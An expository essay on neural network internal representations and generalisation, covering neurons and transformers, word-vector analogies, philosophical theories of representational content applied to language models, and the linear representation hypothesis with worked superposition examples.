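# What neural networks represent internally and how they generalise beyond training data

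## What a trained network is and which questions it raises

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers inside it, which a training procedure sets through small corrections over many examples. Such networks label photographs, translate between languages and generate chatbot replies, even for photographs and sentences that were not in their training data. Researchers disagree about why this works and about what the numbers inside a network represent while it runs. The two disputes are linked because someone who thinks a chess-playing network represents the board internally will expect it to cope with strange positions, while someone who thinks it has stored many surface patterns will expect trouble when those patterns change.

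### Neurons, layers and training

The basic component is the neuron. It multiplies each input by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. A common function, ReLU, replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. With inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −3, and a bias of 1, the total is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so a neuron using ReLU outputs 0. If the second input drops to 0, the total and the output are both 2. The neuron's output for a given set of inputs is called its activation.

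Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. A layer's activations form a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each neuron. Layers between the input and the output are called "hidden". Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) pointed out in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that a network without hidden layers has "no internal representation", so it depends on the coding supplied by the outside world and maps similar inputs to similar outputs. Hidden layers allow the network to recode the input, so that similar inputs can end up far apart and dissimilar ones close together.

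LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in their review *Deep learning*, compare a network's weights to knobs. A typical system at the time had hundreds of millions of them. In their example, the network takes an image and outputs a score for each category. An objective function measures how far these scores are from the desired ones. The learning algorithm then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the amount by which the error would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step against the gradient and repeats the process with further examples. If raising a weight by 0.001 would raise the error by 0.002, the slope is 2, and with a step size of 0.01 the procedure lowers that weight by 0.02. The procedure uses only the error at the output and assigns no meaning to the neurons in between, so researchers have to find out afterwards what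 the hidden layers represent.

### The transformer

Most of the evidence in later sections comes from language models, and nearly all of these are transformers, the design that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model stores a vector for each token, called its embedding, which was 512 numbers long in the original design. The model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Ordinary text can serve as training data because the token that actually came next is the right answer.

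Between the two ends the model keeps one vector at each token position, the residual stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, the stream at any depth is simply the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Every layer takes its input from the stream through a matrix multiplication and adds its result back in. Layers of two types alternate:

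- An attention layer moves information between positions. Each position produces three vectors, a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key (a sum that the next part works through) determines how much of the other position's value passes across. In "Anna lost her keys because she", such a layer can carry information about Anna to the position of "she". Models that predict the next token also have a mask, which, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) defines it, restricts each position to what precedes it. Several attention "heads" do this side by side.
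- An MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It computes max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, where x is the vector at that position, the W's are matrices of weights and the b's are biases. In the original transformer this expands 512 numbers to 2,048 hidden units and shrinks them back to 512. "Neuron", in a transformer, usually means one of those hidden units.

A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, Elhage and colleagues calculate, a hundred neurons have contributed to the stream for every dimension it has. The stream's coordinates also have no special standing, unlike MLP neurons, which the ReLU acts on individually. If you rotated the whole stream and adjusted every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave exactly the same. Researchers looking for meaning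 in the stream therefore look for directions, since they have little reason to inspect its coordinates one at a time.

### Reading a direction

A direction is an arrow of length 1 in activation space. To read how far an activation vector extends along it, one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives their dot product. Let the activation be h = (3, 1) and the direction d = (0.6, 0.8). Then

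h · d = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6.

The activation (4, −3) is a longer arrow than h, but its reading along d is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 because it is at right angles to d. Reading a single coordinate is a special case. For example, the reading of h along the direction (1, 0) is its first number, 3. The cosine similarity of two arrows is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it measures how closely they point the same way, whatever their length. For h and d, it is 2.6 / √10, or about 0.82.

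In a real model the sum has hundreds or thousands of terms, but the procedure is the same. When researchers report that a model represents the sentiment of a text along some direction, they mean at least that this sum tends to be high for approving texts and low for hostile ones. The sum alone does not show whether any later layer uses it.

### Meaning in a pattern of activity

Long before the transformer, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) described in *Distributed Representations* how a network could represent a concept without giving it a unit of its own. They contrasted local representations, which use one unit for each entity, with distributed representations, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many entities.

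Their main argument for the distributed scheme was that it helps a network generalise. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. With one unit per animal, training changes the connections of the chimpanzee unit and leaves the gorilla unit unaffected, unless the designer adds an extra mechanism. With distributed patterns, chimpanzees and gorillas share many active units, so the same training also raises the network's estimate that gorillas like onions. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections cancel the change on the units that all apes share, and the fact stays attached to the units that distinguish chimpanzees. The same overlap is harmful when the items are unrelated and the network has to remember each one exactly, an effect called interference.

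Hinton and colleagues also made an argument from efficiency. They considered n units in a k-dimensional space, each responding to any point within a radius r of its own centre. Together, the active units locate a point with an accuracy proportional to n × rᵏ⁻¹. For a six-dimensional feature, doubling the radius multiplies this accuracy by 2⁵ = 32, even though each unit alone becomes less precise. This works only if few features are present at once, a condition that also appears in modern accounts of superposition, the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions.

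The best-known demonstration of the idea comes from word vectors. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) presented the models now known as word2vec. One of them, skip-gram, learns word vectors by training to predict the words that occur near a given word. To find the word that relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big", they computed biggest − big + small and searched for the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. The most famous example, which they credit to earlier work, is king − man + woman, which gives a vector close to that of queen. Their test had 8,869 semantic and 10,675 grammatical questions, and only the exact word counted as correct. Skip-gram vectors of 640 numbers scored 55% on the semantic questions and 59% on the grammatical ones, compared with 9% and 36% for vectors from an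 older recurrent network.

The search excluded the words in the question from the possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how much the results depend on this exclusion. When the question words are allowed, the nearest word to biggest − big + small is usually "small", and across the test set the starting word ranked first in 93% of cases. For plurals, a method that ignored the first pair and returned the nearest neighbour of the third word was right 70% of the time, and even subtracting the offset instead of adding it was right 45% of the time. Overall, the full method scored 60% on the same set of vectors, 36 points above the nearest-neighbour shortcut. The regular offsets therefore exist, but they are weaker and less consistent than the king-and-queen example suggests.

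*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives linear analogies between word vectors from counts of which words appear together. Its model treats a word as a list of attributes with values +1 or −1. With "royal" and "female" as the attributes, king is (+1, −1), man (−1, −1), woman (−1, +1) and queen (+1, +1), so king − man + woman gives (+1, +1), which is queen. If each attribute of a word independently affects which words appear near it, the probability that two words occur together, relative to chance, is a product with one factor per attribute, and its logarithm is a sum. Vectors built from the table of those logarithms are the attribute lists after a linear transformation and a constant shift, so in this idealised model the analogies that hold for the attributes hold exactly for the vectors too. The derivation also accounts for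 an odd earlier finding that the analogies survive when researchers delete from the corpus every pairing of words that exemplifies them.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend this reasoning to "is-a" relations, such as an owl being a bird and a bird an animal. Assuming that words close together in such a hierarchy co-occur more often, they prove that the main axes of variation among the word vectors should separate broad branches first (plants from animals) and finer ones later (birds from fish). They find this order in word2vec and in the vectors that Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, uses to turn its final state into token scores. They conclude that a tidy hierarchy of concepts in a language model need not come from any mechanism devoted to hierarchy. Orderly geometry is good evidence about the statistics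 of the text, but other evidence is needed to determine whether the network uses that geometry as a set of concepts.

### Two kinds of generalisation

Training error is the average error on the examples used for training. For a network f, a measure of error l, and n examples with inputs xᵢ and correct answers yᵢ, it is (1/n) Σ l(xᵢ, yᵢ, f(xᵢ)). People care about the expected error over all the examples the network might be given. They can't compute it because they don't have all those examples, so they estimate it with the test error, which is the same average over examples kept out of training.

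The *Generalization* section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning illustrates the difference between training error and error on new data with two students who prepare for an exam from old papers. Ellie memorises every answer, while Irene has a poor memory but picks up patterns. Their training errors are their error rates on the old papers, which are zero for Ellie and 10% for Irene. On a paper of fresh questions, Irene may well still get only 10% wrong, while Ellie may be unable to answer anything. A low training error is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on new data, especially for deep networks, which are flexible enough to fit even arbitrary answers.

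Irene's success on a fresh paper from the same course is in-distribution generalisation, because the new questions differ from the old ones but come from the same source. The usual mathematics of learning assumes this setting, with training and test examples drawn independently from one distribution. Out-of-distribution generalisation is success on inputs that differ systematically from the training data. Dive into Deep Learning gives an example of how this can fail. The developers of a blood test for a disease were short of samples, so they asked students on campus to donate blood. A classifier could have told the students' samples from the patients' almost perfectly, because the two groups differed in age, hormone levels, diet and alcohol consumption. It would also have done well on held-out samples from the same collection. But those differences would not have helped it distinguish real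 patients with the disease from those without it.

The data in that case fitted at least two rules, "has the disease" and "is not a student", and measuring error on that data could not distinguish between them. A network learns whichever rule training favours. Finding out which rule that is, before the network is used on real patients, requires examining what its hidden layers respond to.

### Visible numbers, unknown function

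Anyone with a trained network's file can read every weight, run any input, record every activation, and change any weight to see how the output changes. One MLP layer of the original transformer contains 2 × 512 × 2,048 weights, about 2.1 million, and all of them can be printed. But this access does not explain what the layer does. Elhage and colleagues compare working that out from the weights to reverse-engineering a compiled program into readable source code. They note that even years after training, makers and users of large models still discover abilities they had not known about. Opacity, in this sense, is a lack of understanding despite complete information. People can also overestimate how well they understand a network. Hinton and colleagues warned in 1986 that people who set every connection by hand may think they understand a network when its behaviour really depends on the whole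 pattern of interacting influences, and that this understanding is then often "illusory".

A trained network raises three questions. What do its internal states represent, and what would make it true that they represent that rather than something else? Why does a network that fits its training data also succeed on new inputs, and on which inputs should we expect it to fail? And how much can we justifiably say about what a model knows, when we can inspect every number in it but don't understand most of its workings?

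## What it takes for an internal state to represent something

Machine-learning researchers often call any activation vector a "representation", whether or not it means anything, so even a vector of noise would qualify. Cognitive scientists reserve the word for entities inside a system that stand for something else, often outside it, which they posit to explain how the system performs a task (Martínez, 2025, *Mental Representation*). Many explanations of network behaviour depend on this stricter sense. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes the error to BERT taking "waltzes" as a verb. Testing that explanation requires knowing what it would be for a state inside BERT to stand for "verb".

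### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that represents something, from its content, which is what the state is about. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the streets are the content. In a network, the vehicle might be the activation of one neuron or the value of the activations along a direction, and the content might be "dog" or "text in French".

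Researchers who study the insides of networks use the word "feature" both for parts of a network and for the properties those parts represent, as *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* shows with quotations. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "Features are connected by weights", which puts features inside the network, but they also wrote of "dog related features, including heads", which belong to dogs. A 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues mostly uses the word for properties such as the colour red or a dog snout, but also applies it to curve detectors, which are parts of a network. The confusion matters because finding a part of a network that represents something takes different evidence from establishing which property it represents. Someone can show that a neuron separates pictures of dogs from pictures of cars and still not know whether its content is "dog" or "furry thing".

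Suppose a language model has an internal state, F, that is active when a text is in French. F is the vehicle, and the theories below differ on what would make "French" its content.

### Information and function

The simplest answer is that F carries information about French, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that this fits the common practice of training a small model, called a probe, to predict some property from a network's activations. But in the best-known version, by the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that a text is French only if the text is French. If F also becomes active on an English menu full of French dish names, it isn't wrong about the menu, because it only ever carried the information that a text is either French or full of French dish names. Every apparent error can be reinterpreted in this way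 as correct information about something broader. Looser notions of information avoid this problem, for example by requiring only that F make French more probable, but then F also carries information about accents, the word "le" and much else.

Dretske therefore added function to the account. Feser (2010) gives the example of a faulty doorbell that rings by itself. We still take the ring to mean that someone pressed the button, because the bell's function is to indicate that. People give doorbells their function, but Dretske thought that biological need and learning could supply natural ones. As Stich describes the learning case, an indicator comes to cause a movement because of what it indicates, and so acquires the function of indicating it. Training a network looks similar. Gradient descent strengthens the connections from F to French vocabulary because French words tended to come next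 when F was active, so F's activity on the menu is a malfunction.

It is hard to say which function the state acquired. If the training data included such menus and F was active on them too, then F indicated "French or a French menu" all along, and training may have given it the function of indicating that. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that Dretske's appeal to learning does not account for the possibility of misrepresentation. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails.

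On Ruth Millikan's theory, set out in *Biosemantics* (1989), what a state represents depends on whatever uses it, which she calls its consumer. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates this with monkeys that run into trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. The first call means "leopard" because running into a tree helps a monkey survive when a leopard is present. A call made when there is no leopard is false, however common false alarms may be. Millikan's theory and informational accounts disagree about certain marine bacteria, whose tiny internal magnets point them towards magnetic north and so away from oxygen-rich water, which harms them. According to DeLancey's notes, *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, the magnets indicate north on an informational account, whereas on Millikan's they represent the way to safety, because they were selected for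 guiding the bacteria there. On her account, a bar magnet held nearby would make them misrepresent the way to safety.

F's consumers are the later layers, which respond by raising the probability of French words. That response lowers the training error when French words do come next, so F's content is French and its activity on the menu is a mistake. A drawback of the theory is that content depends on history. If a random-number generator happened to produce the same weights, the resulting network would behave identically but represent nothing. It is also unclear which history counts. Harding notes that language models go through several training stages with different objectives, and that learning a task from examples in the prompt may or may not count.

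### Shea's combination

Shea's account, developed most fully in the 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, has three parts. Internal states stand in exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation or structural correspondence, they interact in internal processes, and both the relations and the processes help the system perform some task. In Harding's summary, the task must be a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. Correct representation then explains success at the task, and misrepresentation explains failure.

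This gives Shea a way to choose between candidate contents that tend to occur together. The standard case is a frog that snaps at flies. The state that triggers the snap correlates with flies, with food and with small dark moving things. Shea picks the correlation that explains the frog's success without relying on another correlation. Suppose F correlates with both French and accented letters. The correlation with accented letters explains why predicting French words succeeds, but only because accented text is often French, so "French" is the better candidate. The method is less decisive when two candidates explain success about equally well, as "in French" and "by someone writing in French" might.

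Neuroscientists have the same problem. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, recounts how researchers named a brain region the "fusiform face area" in 1997 because it responded more strongly to faces than to other objects. Two years later, another group found that it also responded when car experts looked at cars and bird-watchers looked at birds, which suggested that it handles expert recognition in general. People are experts at recognising faces, so a face is nearly always also an object of expertise. Statistical models can estimate how much each property contributes to the response, but only for the properties researchers thought to include.

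### Structural similarity, and the dispute over language models

Another family of theories uses maps as its model. A map represents a city because relations between its parts mirror relations between parts of the city. According to Artiga (2026), philosophers turned to such "structural representation" partly to answer critics who wanted to eliminate representation from cognitive science, since this idea was supposed to pick out processes that are hard to explain in any other way.

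"Mirroring" is usually defined as a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves a relation. For a thermometer, this means that if one temperature is below another, the height assigned to the first must not exceed the height assigned to the second. The definition allows different temperatures to share a height, as they must on a thermometer that moves in one-centimetre steps from 0 to 100 and so has only 101 heights for infinitely many temperatures. But the definition is very easy to satisfy if the ordering of heights can be chosen to fit the mapping. In *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, Maley maps 0, 1 and 2 °C to 12, 44 and 5 cm, then defines an ordering in which 12 comes before 44 and 44 before 5, so that even this scrambled mapping preserves structure. Maley avoids such cases by requiring physical magnitudes, which already have an order.

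Misrepresentation is also a problem for accounts based on structural similarity. A map with two streets swapped perfectly matches some other possible city, so similarity alone can't make it a bad map of this one. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) accepts that correspondence is not enough by itself, but argues that it can ground content if it plays an appropriate role in the system. On this view, models trained only on text may represent the world beyond it, and whether they do is an empirical question.

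The role a state must play to represent something is currently disputed. In 2026 Maley argued that structural representations, such as maps, and analogue ones, such as thermometers, are the same kind of thing with different numbers of dimensions. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, distinguishes them: a set of states has analogue structure if its arrangement mirrors something, but structural representation occurs only if some operation uses the relations between the states. Attention provides such an operation, since the dot product of a query and a key is a relation between two vectors, and the result affects what the model does next. An older recurrent network, which compresses the text so far into a single vector, has no operation for comparing embeddings. Mallory concludes that a transformer contains several vehicles and formats, which include directions,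 distances that attention makes usable, and arbitrary labels such as the coding of tokens in some systems.

Maley has persuaded Mallory to define mirroring by homomorphism instead of a stricter one-to-one mapping, but not to merge the two kinds of representation. Some of their remaining disagreement is about words, because Maley deliberately leaves open what makes something a representation. Mallory's distinction is still more useful for experiments. Suppose that a model's vectors for languages place French nearer to Italian than to Finnish. This arrangement would be unsurprising, since Nava and Wyart derive orderly geometry from word counts. On Mallory's view, researchers would have to show that some later computation depends on those distances before calling the arrangement structural representation.

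### Interpretation

Interpretationists, of whom Daniel Dennett is the best known, hold that a system has a belief if treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts its behaviour well. They don't look for a special relation between an inner state and the world. Errors are allowed as long as the overall interpretation still predicts better than its rivals. But two interpretations may predict equally well, and then nothing further settles which is right. The approach also ascribes contents to the whole system, without assigning any to F in particular. In *Intro to the Symposium*, Sprevak and Fallon report Shea's suggestion that realists could borrow from this approach by ascribing an agent's representations together rather than one at a time, since those representations have to cohere.

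### Harding's tests on the French state

Harding turns conditions that many of these theories share into tests for language models. Harding intends them as building blocks for a theory and applies them relative to a chosen task, such as predicting the next token in a collection of texts, half of which are French.

1. **Information.** The activations must carry information about the property. Write Z for the label (French or not), h for the activations and H for uncertainty in bits. The information is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), the uncertainty about the label minus what remains once the activations are known. With half the texts in French, H(Z) is 1 bit. The expected loss of a probe is never below H(Z | h), so a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits on new texts shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits.
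2. **Use.** The system must use that information for the task. The researcher changes the activations so that they say less about whether the text is French while leaving everything else in them alone. A probe that was 99% sure of French (an uncertainty of 0.08 bits) might drop to 50% (1 bit). Nobody knows how the later layers decode F, so Harding requires every plausible probe to become less certain. If the model then gets worse at continuing French texts, it was using the information. If nothing changes, F was a by-product.
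3. **Misrepresentation.** It must be possible, at least in principle, for the state to be wrong. On the English menu F is active, the later layers proceed as though the text were French, and the model predicts "avec" where the menu has "with". F is incorrect there because it leads the later layers to treat the text as having a label that it lacks. The test is to change the label on which those layers act and see whether the output changes accordingly.

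There is good reason to say that a state that passes these tests represents French *for this task*. But the tests may not distinguish French from neighbouring contents. If every French text in the collection has accents and no other text does, the state will pass the tests for both "French" and "accented". Only texts with one property and not the other, such as French typed without accents, can help show which it represents.

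*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes the resulting claims less general and so less explanatory. On Harding's criteria, evidence that F represents French in next-token prediction doesn't automatically extend to translation. The 2025 paper also drops the third test because it holds that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers the third test redundant for identifying beliefs, and adds requirements of coherence and uniformity. There is still a good reason to keep the test, because without it a state that merely reacts to French may get the same verdict as one that can be mistaken about French.

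Harding chose task-relativity to avoid the question of whether a model trained on text can refer to anything outside text. The question can be avoided in the French case, where the property belongs to the text itself, but not for a state that supposedly represents Paris. Sprevak and Fallon summarise an argument by Coelho Mollo and Millière that language models have contents that do not depend on human interpreters, and that they need no senses or body to have them.

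### Is the whole network a model of something?

Scientists also use trained networks as models of the weather or of proteins, which raises the separate question of whether a model as a whole represents its target. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, distinguishes two senses of representation. In the functional sense, an internal state represents if it has identifiable effects on behaviour or helps to achieve a goal. In the relational sense, a model as a whole corresponds to a target. Duede thinks it trivial that networks represent in the functional sense. Whether they represent in the relational sense is a harder question, and this kind of representation comes in degrees. In a linear regression, y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + ε, nearly every term stands for something in the target. A lattice gas, which imitates flowing liquid with points hopping on a grid, reproduces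 large-scale patterns even though a real liquid has no grid.

Duede thinks neural networks are similar to the lattice gas. Their inputs and outputs stand for quantities in the target, such as a person's height in centimetres, but there is no good evidence that their hidden units do. A layer doesn't represent the target just because it transforms a layer that does. Similarly, a photograph of a painting of an orchard is a picture of the painting, not of the orchard, even if it preserves information about the orchard. One materials-science group concluded from its network's activations that early layers respond to the presence of particular elements and later ones to interactions between them. Duede objects that this conclusion assumes the kind of content it was supposed to establish.

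Emily Sullivan reached a similar position in 2023 through a different argument. According to Kieval's *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, she argues that sceptics demand too much similarity between a model and its target. She holds that highly idealised toy models represent their targets because scientists interpret them in ways that let them draw valid inferences, and that neural networks represent in much the same way.

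Kieval (2026) replies that users of standard networks don't do this interpreting. Someone using a toy model matches its parts to parts of the target and reasons from one to the other, whereas someone using a standard network reads off a prediction and believes it. Kieval says that probes and interventions mainly explain the network, because evidence that it uses some property of the target need not give scientists a model they can reason with. Kieval also thinks that calling any inference from a network to the world "representation" risks making the word trivial. Kieval's solution is to design networks to obey constraints that hold for the target. For example, the builders of AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, made its estimated distances between amino acids respect the triangle inequality, as real distances must. Such constraints give some reason to expect that the network has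 learned real structure, even when nobody can read its hidden layers.

Kieval's argument is convincing for off-the-shelf networks used only for prediction. It is compatible with F passing all of Harding's tests, because a model can use the fact that a text is French without helping a linguist study French. The target also matters. Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that a language model, taken as a scientific model, directly represents a class of appropriate texts that its makers constructed, not the world those texts describe.

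### The sceptic

A sceptic can accept every measurement so far and still deny that F has any content. On this view, the weights and activations determine what the model does, and "French" is a word that researchers add for their own convenience. William Ramsey's 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered* (reviewed in Tonneau's *Metaphor and Truth*, 2011) argues that much of what cognitive scientists call representation is closer to a receptor or a causal go-between. Sprevak and Fallon report that John Krakauer and Ramsey now make a similar case about neuroscience. Krakauer and Ramsey argue that calling a state a "causal mediator" explains and predicts just as well as calling it a representation, and that a claim of representation should depend on further evidence, such as how higher-level computations use the state. Frances Egan has objected that content explains nothing in Shea's own theory,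 and Shea addresses this objection in his replies to reviewers of *Representation in Cognitive Science*.

The best reply is that the causal story is incomplete. A list of activations for a contract, a poem and a misspelt text message, all in French, describes three different calculations. It doesn't explain why the same state helps in all three, or why training produced that state. The fact that the texts are French explains both. Shea argues that this pattern is common in nature because selection and learning favour robust outcomes, and a good way to achieve them is to exploit relations to the world through internal computation. Poldrack adds that memorising cases wouldn't work. A greyscale photograph of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels with 256 possible values each, which allows more images than there are atoms in the universe. A system that recognises cats therefore has to contain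 states that reflect how the world is organised.

This is a strong reason to think that some property of the text explains what F does, however researchers describe it, but a weaker reason to think that the property is exactly "French". Where the tests can't distinguish French from closely related properties, calling the property "French" is partly the researcher's choice, and the sceptic is right to that extent.

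## The view that concepts are directions in activation space

Much current research on language models assumes a particular answer to the question of what the vehicles in a network are. On this answer, the state that stands for "French" is a direction in activation space, and the strength of the concept in a text is how far the activation extends along that direction. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. The name spread after Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed it as a general description of neural networks. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give a compact formal version. Let f₁(x), …, fₙ(x) be the strengths of n features in an input x, and let h(x) be the activation vector. The hypothesis holds for those features if there are fixed directions w₁, …, wₙ such that, for typical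 inputs,

h(x) ≈ f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + … + fₙ(x)wₙ.

Suppose "French" has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "about cookery" has (−0.8, 0.6). A French text with strength 2 on the first feature and 1 on the second has the activation 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.4, 2.2). Its dot product with the French direction is 0.24 + 1.76 = 2, and with the cookery direction it is −0.32 + 1.32 = 1, so the dot products recover both strengths exactly. The network may need many non-linear steps to work out whether a text is French. The hypothesis only says that the result is added to the activation as a multiple of a fixed direction.

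Elhage and colleagues give a practical reason to expect this. The next layer begins with a matrix multiplication, so a neuron there can respond to French in a single step if its input weights point along the French direction. If the network stored the feature non-linearly, it would need extra layers to extract it.

The term "feature" is hard to define. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat". If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes a chemical structure that a protein-folding network has discovered but no chemist has noticed yet. "Toy Models of Superposition" uses a working definition that it describes as slightly circular: a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron.

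### More features than dimensions

A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with m. In superposition, a network uses these overlapping directions to represent more than m features. This causes interference, because a reading along one direction also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

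Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off in a network small enough to understand completely. Its input x is a list of n artificial features. Each is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to rebuild it as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The i-th column of W is the direction wᵢ of feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives its dot product with every direction, and b is a list of biases. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

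An example with three features in two dimensions shows how the network can succeed. In this example, b = 0 and the three directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is −½, so WᵀW has 1 on its diagonal and −½ everywhere else.

- With one active feature, x = (1, 0, 0), the dot products are (1, −½, −½). The ReLU removes the negative numbers and returns (1, 0, 0), which is exactly right.
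- With two active features, x = (1, 1, 0), the dot products are (½, ½, −1), and the output is (½, ½, 0). Both features come back at half strength.
- If the second feature is faint, x = (1, 0.2, 0), the dot products are (0.9, −0.3, −0.6). The output is (0.9, 0, 0), and the faint feature has disappeared.
- With all three fully active, the directions cancel and h = (0, 0), the same as for an empty input. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out, no decoder of any kind could tell those two inputs apart.

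Whether this arrangement is worthwhile therefore depends on how often features are active together. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, only about one in a hundred of the inputs with any active feature has two or more, so the network can represent a third feature and rarely make a mistake. If each is active half the time, the network gets four in seven of those inputs wrong. The arrangement also needs the ReLU. Without it, even a single active feature would produce false readings of −½ on the other two. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

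Training produces such arrangements by itself. A network with two dimensions for five features of different importance represented only the two most important when features were usually active. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the directions in each pair opposite each other. At 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a dot product of about +0.31, which a ReLU doesn't remove, so the network learned slightly negative biases to remove this interference and longer directions to compensate for the biases. In larger networks with equally important features, many features formed triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this neatness is partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

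Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are weak evidence of superposition. Superposition would explain them, because if a layer represents more features than it has neurons, there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own. But Shi and colleagues note that rotating two perpendicular feature directions by 45 degrees also makes two neurons respond to both features, even though the directions stay perpendicular. Some researchers now regard inferring superposition from polysemantic neurons as a misreading.

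### Storing a feature and reading it back

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates linear representation from linear accessibility. Linear representation is the hypothesis as stated, that a network builds an activation h as the sum given above. Linear accessibility, or readability, is the further claim that a simple reading can recover each feature. It requires a fixed probe vector bᵢ for each feature such that bᵢ · h differs from the feature's true strength by less than some tolerance ε.

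The probe vector need not be the direction that represents the feature. Suppose a network stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). These directions have a dot product of 0.6, so a probe that uses the cat direction also picks up "happy". The probe vector (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with the cat direction and 0 with the happy direction, so it measures only "cat". A feature can therefore have one direction for writing, which is added to an activation to strengthen the feature, and another for reading, whose dot product with the activation measures how strong the feature already is.

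A network can also represent a feature linearly without making it linearly readable. Shi and colleagues consider two features, each either 0 or 1, that share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, except when both are active, and that overlap becomes negligible as the features become rarer. But the best linear estimate of either feature leaves half its variance unexplained, however rare the features are. A feature may therefore be present even if a linear probe estimates it poorly.

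Garg and colleagues prove that the distinction affects how much a layer can hold. Suppose there are n possible features and at most k are active at once.

| How the features are read | Number of dimensions |
|---|---|
| By a non-linear search for the sparsest explanation | On the order of k log(n/k) is enough |
| By fixed linear probes | On the order of k² log n is enough, and at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary |

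The first row is a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, and the second row is new. The k² arises because, when k features are active, their overlaps with a given probe can all have the same sign and add up. To keep the total error below ε, each overlap should be below about ε/k. The typical overlap between random directions is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions, so the layer needs a number of dimensions proportional to (k/ε)². The difficult part of the proof shows that no other arrangement does much better, even with different directions for reading and writing. For features that are either present or absent, adding a bias and an activation function to the probe doesn't help much either.

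Because the number of features, n, appears only inside a logarithm, doubling a layer's width roughly squares the number of features it can store for a given k. Doubling k, the number of features active at once, roughly quadruples the width that linear probes need. A layer can therefore store a very large number of concepts but make only a limited number of them easy to read at any moment. The theorem concerns the best possible arrangement of features and the worst possible input, so it doesn't show that trained language models come near this capacity.

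### Features that occur together

Real features are rarely independent. Elhage and colleagues tested a simple form of correlation, in which sets of features were always active together. The network placed these features at right angles when there was room, and side by side otherwise. Features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions.

Prieto and colleagues used the same kind of network on more realistic data and found that interference between correlated features can be useful. Each of their inputs marks which of the 10,000 most frequent words in an encyclopaedia corpus, excluding words such as "the", occur in a stretch of text. Suppose the directions for "December" and "Christmas" both have a squared length of ⅔ and a dot product of ⅓. In a text that mentions both words, each is reconstructed as ⅔ + ⅓ = 1, where the ⅓ is interference from the other word. In a text that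 mentions only December, the interference gives "Christmas" a false value of ⅓, which a negative bias can remove.

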